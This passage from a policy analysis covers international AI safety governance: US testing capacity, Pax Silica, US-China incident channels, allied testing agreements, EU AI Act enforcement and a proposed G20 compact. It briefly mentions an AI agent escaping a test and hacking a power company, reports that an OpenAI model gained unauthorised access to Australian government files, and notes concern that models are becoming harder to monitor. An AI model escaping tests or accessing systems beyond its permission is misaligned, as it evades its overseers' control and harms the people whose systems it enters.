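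In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. She points out that there is not yet a pool of qualified auditors, and that an auditor would be working for the company it audits. Because there are only about five leading developers, she writes, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. She adds that common audit standards would reduce duplicated work but would also give industry a single set of rules to influence.

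CAISI would need more money in either case. Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year, roughly ten times CAISI's reported budget. Even that might not be enough to meet the blueprint's timetable. OpenAI wants the law to set a deadline for each evaluation and to let developers release a model without penalty if CAISI misses it. If CAISI had the staff to test only two models at a time and companies submitted three in the same week, the third could reach the public without an official test.

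Allied institutes could take some of this work. If Britain tested the third model by an agreed method and CAISI accepted the result, the deadline would be much less of a problem. OpenAI did not propose this, but it wrote that companies should remain free to share models with "trusted third-party evaluators" before or during CAISI's review. If that had been the rule in September and had covered foreign government institutes, the White House would have found it harder to ask companies to make Britain wait.

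### Whether a failed test would bind anyone

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted American leadership, but they disagreed about what a government should be able to do with a bad result. Suppose a joint test finds that a new American model gives real help with making a pathogen, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The consequences would depend on whose rules applied:

- Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend repairs. The developer could release the model anyway but would have to publish the findings and its response.
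- Under the framework that Anthropic published a week before the lunch, the US government could block the release or reverse it, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.
- Under the EU's existing law, the AI Office could restrict the model in Europe whatever Washington decided.
- In Britain, the government could warn the public, but it has no power to stop the release.

A coalition would therefore have to decide whether its members owed each other a particular response or only information. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports that, according to an OpenAI official, Carney likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board at the lunch. Carney used to chair that board, and he made the comparison publicly in September. The comparison suggests that information and peer pressure might be enough.

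The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the global financial crisis. Its members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators. They watch for dangers to the financial system and agree on recommendations, which have no legal force. Each country decides how to put these into law, and the members review one another's progress. For example, the board publishes a list of banks whose failure would threaten the whole system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

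An AI version could work similarly. Members might agree on how to test whether a model can break into a computer network and what level of ability should cause concern. The European Union could require the test by law, the United States could write it into its agreements with developers, and Britain could ask companies to take it. Because no country would have to give a foreign body power over its industry, this would be much easier to agree on than a treaty.

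Financial regulators already had strong powers over banks when they joined the board, which weakens the comparison. A recommendation about capital matters because a regulator can punish a bank that ignores it. Most governments have no such power over AI developers, and most have no leading developer within their borders. A stability board for AI would send much of its advice to governments that could only ask American companies to follow it.

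### The argument for enforcement

Two weeks after the summit, the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, published a commentary that recommended accepting the companies' offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable, on the grounds that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Brookings also wants standards for how AI companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers fair access to models and computing power. It suspects that the companies would prefer purely technical standards, which look like accountability without providing much. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Google and Meta, but those companies would be unlikely to choose its recommendations.

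Brookings cites two precedents. The first is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that fall short can be blacklisted, which damages their access to finance. The second is the Basel Committee, which sets rules on bank capital that national regulators enforce. Brookings gets this history wrong, though the mistake doesn't affect its argument. Central bankers founded the committee in 1974, and the Basel III rules came after the 2008 crisis.

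Neither precedent involves an international body that can punish a company. The Basel rules depend on national regulators, and the blacklist works because banks everywhere become wary of the countries on it. Brookings' position is therefore closer to Carney's than it first appears, since both would have an international group agree on standards and leave enforcement to others, though Brookings insists that the standards be enforced.

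The blacklist is harder to copy. It puts pressure on countries whose rules are too weak, but in AI the rules that matter most are those of the United States, and a US-led coalition is unlikely to blacklist the United States. A penalty that could fall only on smaller members would do little about the riskiest models and would strengthen European suspicions.

In its blueprint, OpenAI objects to enforcement for a different reason, arguing that a single government gatekeeper should not stand between developers and the public and that a strong system needs many sources of expertise. Khan considers this concern legitimate but notes that removing the gatekeeper removes the only hard stop. Publishing a bad result after release, or suing the developer after a disaster, would not undo the disaster.

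A more practical objection is that some of the tests aren't good enough to enforce. Khan writes that researchers have no accepted way to measure a loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement. If a coalition made an immature test compulsory, companies would learn to pass it, and ten governments would have to agree to replace it. This is a reason to enforce only the better tests. Governments have more experience with cyber and biological testing, though the unstable scores of 2024 suggest that even there they should use several tests and avoid a single cut-off.

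A voluntary reporting scheme accompanies the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, and the number of organisations that publish reports under it rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026. Supporters of voluntary standards can cite this as evidence that companies will join a voluntary system, and the reports make companies' claims easier to compare. Advocates of enforcement worry that companies would not delay a valuable product because of a bad report, and the participation figures don't show whether any would.

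The best compromise is probably to start with a body like Carney's and write a few of its standards into national law as the tests improve. The American law would take the longest. Lehane called national legislation "critical" to an international framework, and he is right that allies can't rely on a US standard that exists only in voluntary agreements. OpenAI has another motive for saying so, because the federal law it wants would also override state laws on the same risks.

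### How a member could lose access

Under Altman's version of the forum, members would get access in return for following the rules, so they would need to know what counts as a breach and who decides. Letting a user in a hostile country reach a restricted model would clearly be a breach, but it is less clear whether fining an American AI company under a member's own law, or taxing one, would be. Allies would have good reason to ask, because the United States had already suspended its technology deal with Britain over tax and food.

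Only the US government could promise access, because developers have to obey its export orders. A decision by the coalition's members would have little effect if the Commerce Department could overrule it within hours.

Scott and Pan report that some allies already fear an American "kill switch". They recommend that Washington agree on contingency plans with its partners and give them better assurances of continued service. An agreement could, for instance, allow cut-offs only for security reasons and require 30 days' notice. Washington would want to keep the power to act at once in an emergency, so the agreement could allow an immediate suspension that lapsed after a few weeks unless American officials showed their allies the evidence for extending it.

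## The Pax Silica declaration and the parallel talks with China

At Évian, Amodei wanted democracies to trade chips among themselves and leave China out. The US State Department already led a coalition with a similar aim, Pax Silica, though membership was not limited to democracies. The department founded it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and chips. On 15 November 2026 ten of its members signed a declaration and agreed to set up working groups, one of which may deal with the security of AI models. Four days later President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and AI safety was among the subjects of their talks.

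### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the founding signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Some lists, such as the one in Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, also include the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and by August ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, counted 25 signatories.

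Pax Silica and the Network overlap, but the Network consists of government offices that test AI models, while most Pax Silica members are countries that can contribute to a supply chain. Chile and Kazakhstan, which joined in the summer, have large mining industries, and the Gulf states have energy and money for data centres.

Six of the Network's ten members signed the November declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Canada, the EU, France and Kenya did not. The other four signatories (India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) are not members. France is one of Pax Silica's most vocal critics and has described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews.

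MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement in June favouring pro-growth policies over strict rules for AI. Many of the coalition's members signed it, which would be an obstacle for anyone who wants Pax Silica to set safety rules.

### What the ten governments signed

The declaration's full title is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Most of the declaration defines two things the signatories want to protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text.

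"Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production that AI supply chains depend on. A technology qualifies only if it would also give a hostile actor who obtained it a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could seriously threaten the signatories' economic or national security.

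"Critical infrastructure" covers the physical and digital systems that support these supply chains, such as ports, energy, communications and the platforms that manage them. The signatories are concerned about disruption and hostile control of these systems, and about leaks of the data that passes through them.

Applied to some possible events, the definitions cover theft much better than they cover unsafe models:

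- If hackers stole the weights of an unreleased model, the theft would almost certainly count.
- If criminals used a model that was already on sale to plan a biological attack, it might count as misuse, but only if the signatories treat the model itself as a sensitive technology.
- If an AI agent broke out of a test without anyone's help, it would be hard to call that theft, transfer or misuse.
- If a DNA company filled a dangerous order, it would not count, because AI supply chains don't depend on synthetic DNA.

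The signatories accepted very few duties. They affirmed that protecting these things is "a shared endeavor" and repeated the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies. The only new action they resolved to take was to set up working groups. They set no deadline, promised no money, and did not agree on a list of sensitive technologies or on who would write one. *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an article on the Italian technology news site Key4biz, describes the declaration as a non-binding political understanding.

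The text does not mention model evaluation, pre-deployment tests or biosecurity.

### Europe's reservations

Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had concerns about the draft. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*, some governments wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive, because they feared that Washington could use a vague definition to introduce restrictions and then ask allies to follow. They had in mind a 2025 Biden administration rule that would have limited sales of the most advanced AI chips to some EU countries but not others, which is hard to reconcile with a single market where goods move freely. Trump withdrew the rule before it took effect.

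The EU also worried that Washington could use the proposed working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" to put pressure on European rules, including the AI Act.

The term "super intelligence" caused a further problem because the AI Act already defines artificial intelligence. The Commission asked for a note clarifying that the two terms mean the same thing in the EU, and the signed text has a similar footnote for "some participants". Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, raises a more substantial objection. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems smarter than humans in every respect, and if officials apply the word to all AI, they can no longer use it to mark the point at which a system needs closer checks.

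On 11 November the EU's governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, but the EU did not join the signatories four days later. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Turkish outlet Anews. None of the four seems to have announced a signature by early December. The Commission's signature would matter most for testing, because it would bring in the one Network member with strong legal powers over models.

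### The working group on security and resilience

The State Department proposed five working groups, which would cover policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and "SI security and resilience". Its announcement did not give the last group's remit or list its members. The groups had apparently not begun work when the meeting ended. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates' state news agency, still called them "proposed" on 18 November and reported that participants had discussed what they could deliver over the next six months, or by about May 2027.

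The meeting offers the best clues to the security group's purpose. Sharaf, an Emirati official, discussed "end-to-end security" for AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. He also discussed protecting infrastructure from attack with managers of The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. Israel's government stressed the leakage of know-how. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, the government expects the joint groups to protect critical technologies and infrastructure.

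All this suggests that the group is concerned with theft and disruption. Its work could still include some testing, because evaluators can measure a model's security. They might check whether an intruder can copy a model's weights, or whether an attacker can hijack an agent, which CAISI already studies. Weight theft also matters for safety, since a thief can remove the model's safeguards. But even a model that no one can steal may tell a paying customer how to culture a pathogen, and nothing public suggests that the group will test for that.

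### China's response

China's foreign ministry criticised the declaration the next day, although the signatories had referred only to "hostile actors", without naming China. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. When a reporter asked whether China would raise the matter at the summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the leaders' meeting.

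Beijing reacted more sharply to an export rule that the US Commerce Department issued within a day of the signing. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures.

The rule also affected Singapore, an ally that helped found Pax Silica and had just signed a declaration about protecting these supply chains together. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Washington may have had good reason to worry about chips passing through Singapore, but it evidently treated the country as a risk despite its membership, which was close to what the Europeans had feared.

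### The talks with Beijing

In late September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI".

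An incident channel is meant to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick message that it was an accident, with technical details to help stop the agent, could prevent retaliation. But Chinese officials would have to believe the message, which is easier if the two sides have dealt with each other before. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for building that experience in advance.

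The discussions widened in November to include testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, which cited Reuters. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described what the two sides would share as "best practices".

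The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Very little of what they reportedly agreed is in writing.

| Date | Subject | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | A dialogue on AI; a channel for incidents | Both governments' written statements |
| Around 12 November | Plans for warnings and for sharing ways of testing | Bessent's remarks |
| 19 November | More coordination on AI safety risks; AI to stay under human control | China's account of the meeting |
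| 20 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's remarks |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |

China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), presents human control as something Xi called for and does not mention tests. Bessent's statement on military decisions is the most specific, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump did not explain what the guardrails were. He later said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (*Bessent*, Frudd, 2026).

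The incident channel was not working on 16 November, and officials still relied on direct contact between senior figures. After the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two countries had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, and that its scope was unclear. This is weaker than September's agreement to establish one. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel had opened or that they had exchanged any testing methods.

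Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI talks had achieved little by that measure.

### Whether a supply-chain coalition can take on safety

Pax Silica's members control things AI developers need, which gives them leverage the Network lacks. They could, for example, refuse to sell advanced chips to a data centre unless its customers had their models tested. The Trump administration also wants American AI exports to come with security requirements, and a testing requirement could be one of them.

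International bodies sometimes expand in this way. The Financial Action Task Force started with money laundering and added terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. But that was a fairly small step, because banks could use much the same checks on customers and payments for both. Tracking a shipment of chips has little in common with finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so Pax Silica would need different experts. Members of both groups, such as Britain, Japan and the EU, could lend theirs, but it would be simpler for them to keep working through the Network.

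The coalition's membership is another obstacle. Testers share sensitive findings only with people they trust, and 25 governments is a large group to trust. The coalition also lacks Canada and France, and it would be hard to set allied safety standards without them. Its leaders also want to build and sell AI quickly, which strict tests could slow.

Pax Silica could more plausibly take on model security. Its members have a commercial reason to prevent theft, they have already agreed that theft is a problem, and a shared standard for protecting weights would be useful to the testing institutes. If the security group invites those institutes to help write one by May, that would suggest the coalition is moving towards safety, while a programme limited to ports and power lines would suggest otherwise.

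### Sharing test methods with a rival

Bessent sees no conflict between competing with China and agreeing on limits with it. In his CNBC interview he said that the United States had to stay ahead because any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That claim is too broad, since an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to Australian government files two months earlier. In September Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* records that he put the American lead at a year or more. UK AISI's comparison of Chinese open-weight models with older American ones suggests that the lead on cyber tasks is smaller, at four to seven months.

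How much the United States would risk by sharing "ways of testing" depends on what it shares. Explaining general methods to Chinese officials would carry almost no risk, because the methods are already public. Anyone in Beijing can download Inspect, the British testing software, or read the Network's advice on prompts and automated judges. Sharing these methods could also benefit allies, because people in allied countries use Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese developer that tested a model such as Kimi K3 more thoroughly might find a problem in time to withhold the weights.

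The questions in a private test are much more sensitive. They could end up in a model's training data, and questions about weapons also reveal which steps American and British experts consider difficult. Testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, but these are also risky to share because an army or a hacker would need them too. Results are riskier still if they describe a jailbreak that works on a model American companies use. Warnings about an incident in progress are an exception, because withholding them could do more harm.

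The United States could share public methods and urgent warnings with China without damaging its work with allies, but allies may not be sure that it shares nothing else. If British testers thought a method they had developed with CAISI might reach Beijing, they would probably share less with CAISI. Intelligence services deal with this problem by getting a partner's consent before passing on its material, and the testing institutes could do the same.

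The timing of the September announcement probably made Washington look as if it favoured China, because it came a day after Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain. China did not receive any models either, and Britain soon regained its access, so Washington was not treating its rival better than its ally. But it had promised Beijing a dedicated channel for AI incidents, while a month later the G7's digital ministers had only recognised a need to coordinate such information. Washington could avoid appearing to favour China by simultaneously sending its allies every warning it sends to Beijing.

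## Agreements among allies without the United States

America's allies also make agreements on AI testing with one another, and these give some idea of what the allies could still do if the United States stopped cooperating. Britain is a party to most of them. It has the best-funded testing institute and already coordinates the Network.

Allies were making these agreements before the dispute over access to new models. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on evaluation practice and to share research findings. In June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI, about three months before reports of the White House's request to withhold new models from British testers.

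### Britain's agreements with Canada and Norway

On 13 October, two days after the first report that Washington had restored Britain's access, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from May 2024. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to evaluate them, but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Both countries have already taken part in the Network's joint exercises, so inexperience probably doesn't explain their caution.

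They will also improve how they share information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The choice is practical because officials already trust these channels with secrets, and a report that describes a working attack needs that protection. But the most sensitive reports under an agreement made without the United States may therefore pass through an alliance that includes it.

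The agreement with Norway, signed on 12 November, is looser. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers "committed to explore" six areas of work, including computing infrastructure, military AI, and cooperation on testing between UK AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any work depends on available resources. Norway is not a member of the Network, so it may gain more from British advice than Canada does.

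| Subject | Britain and Canada | Britain and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and risks | Regular exchanges promised | To be explored |
| Common standards | Joint work promised | Dialogue to be explored |
| Sensitive reports | Better sharing promised | Not mentioned |
| Staff exchanges | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Coordinated evaluations | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| Access to unreleased models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

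The last row matters most for pre-deployment tests. Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased American model can break into a type of industrial control system. Under the new partnership, UK AISI could teach Canadian testers how it ran the test and tell them that this kind of attack is becoming easier. It might need the developer's permission to name the model or share the results, and it could not give the Canadians the model itself.

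### The call for control of frontier models

A larger group of governments backs the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to consider an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

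The first 22 signatories included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the president of the European Commission, so half of the Network's members were represented. The United States, China and Britain were not among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. Most of the signatories also lack the power to make testing mandatory for American developers.

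Britain's absence drew criticism at home. The former minister Darren Jones thought Britain should have signed with its "natural allies". Quoted in Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Jones attributed the government's wish to align with Washington partly to UK AISI's special access to American models. If he was right, the caution brought little benefit, because the White House's request to withhold models from Britain became public the same week. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said his own plan for the G20 would bring together initiatives such as Norway's.

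### The European Union's use of its powers

The EU can require companies to answer its requests for information, and it began doing so within four weeks of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. The first set asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

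*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

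The Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation or a fine under these rules by early December. In an open letter, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use their full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, since companies' own declarations determine which models face the strictest duties.

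The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

Other governments can learn from the EU's methods without seeing its case files. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has advised both the EU and Britain, described the European approach in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. Researchers start with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and use historical data to estimate the danger without AI. Then they measure how much a model adds to that danger. The EU encourages researchers to publish their methods.

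It is less clear whether the AI Office shares results with institutes outside the EU. It has published joint work through the Network, but those exercises used open models. Answers to a formal request are likely to contain trade secrets, so the Commission would need firm confidentiality terms before sharing them with UK AISI. British testers might hesitate to send their findings to the AI Office because doing so could lead to an enforcement case.

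### Burnham's plan for a G20 compact

Burnham wants a much wider agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in December 2026. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he hoped its members would agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles:

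- Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to spot problems and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

He also offered UK AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluations. The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December.

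Burnham cited a letter from UK AISI to explain the urgency. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, quotes these passages.

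The letter is a serious warning from people who have tested some of the most capable models, but a lack of evidence that safety techniques will work does not show that they will fail. Burnham's phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", sounds more certain than the institute did. The letter supports more testing and research whether or not the techniques turn out to work, though it does not show that a G20 agreement is the best way to get them.

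Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the summit, yet his government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British officials had earlier threatened to legislate if developers were not open about new models. That threat is weaker if a bill may not reach Parliament until after November 2027.

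The G20's existing position is a further obstacle. In September all its members, including Britain, backed the Carolina Principles, an American text that favours rules for particular industries and opposes new regulatory bodies for AI. This text is also non-binding. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that leaders would be asked to adopt it formally at the Florida summit, where Burnham is due to outline his ideas. The two texts are compatible on paper, because an existing body such as UK AISI could do the independent assessments. An international institution like the one Finland and Norway called for would be harder to reconcile with the American principles, although Australia, Canada and Germany endorsed both the call and the principles within weeks.

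Burnham needs to decide how far to go without the largest AI powers. A source familiar with the British discussions suggested "a coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article. Few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain will probably begin with private talks. If Burnham insists on American and Chinese consent, he may get a text as mild as the Carolina Principles. If he goes ahead without the two countries, the members could agree on stricter tests, but most of the companies they want to test would be based in countries that had not signed.

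### What allies can replace

Allies can do a good deal of technical work without the United States. They can improve testing methods on open-weight models, as the Network has done, and can use British software to do so. Their institutes can specialise, one in cyber tests and another in biology, for example, and check each other's results. If CAISI stopped taking part in the Network, the other members would lose a small team with valuable contacts. The expertise of the National Security Agency and the American weapons laboratories would be harder to replace.

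Staff are easier to lose. Canal told Axios that British government testers had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. A staff exchange can spread skills between institutes, but it does not increase the number of skilled people, and American companies can outbid all the allied governments.

Allies cannot give one another early access to American models. The US government interrupted Britain's access in September and restored it in October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, treated the restoration as a big win for Britain. None of Britain's new partners could have provided the models it had lost access to. In December, the National Cyber Security Centre based its warning about the newest models on tests of two American ones.

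### The leverage of the European market

The best argument against this pessimism is that American developers want European customers and would presumably rather be evaluated than lose them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), although Meta has not.

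A hypothetical developer with worldwide sales of €50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU, could be fined up to €1.5 billion, or 3% of its turnover. It would lose about €10 billion in sales if the Commission kept its models off the EU market for a year. The power to restrict a model is therefore a much stronger threat than the fine, and a sensible company would go to some trouble to avoid a restriction.

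This leverage works best for models that companies already sell in Europe or are about to sell there. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. But the Commission normally has to ask for information first, so the model may be on sale before the evaluation starts unless the company cooperates early.

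The EU has much less leverage over a model that a company does not offer in Europe. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no European sales of the model to lose. The threat of a fine also could not overcome an American export ban. Europeans could still suffer if such a model escaped from a test or someone stole it.

Using the leverage also carries risks for Europe. A ban would deprive European companies of a model they might need to defend their networks. Washington could also retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission has good reason to save its strongest powers for clear cases, but if it never uses them, developers will stop taking them seriously. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that called for early enforcement,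 expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

Allies could gain more leverage over AI developers by acting together. If the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all required the same pre-deployment test, a developer that refused would lose far more customers than if only the EU required it, and one that agreed would take the test only once. But Britain would need a new law, and the Japanese and South Korean governments have their own technology deals with the United States to protect. The EU is also still seeking American support. After Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time.
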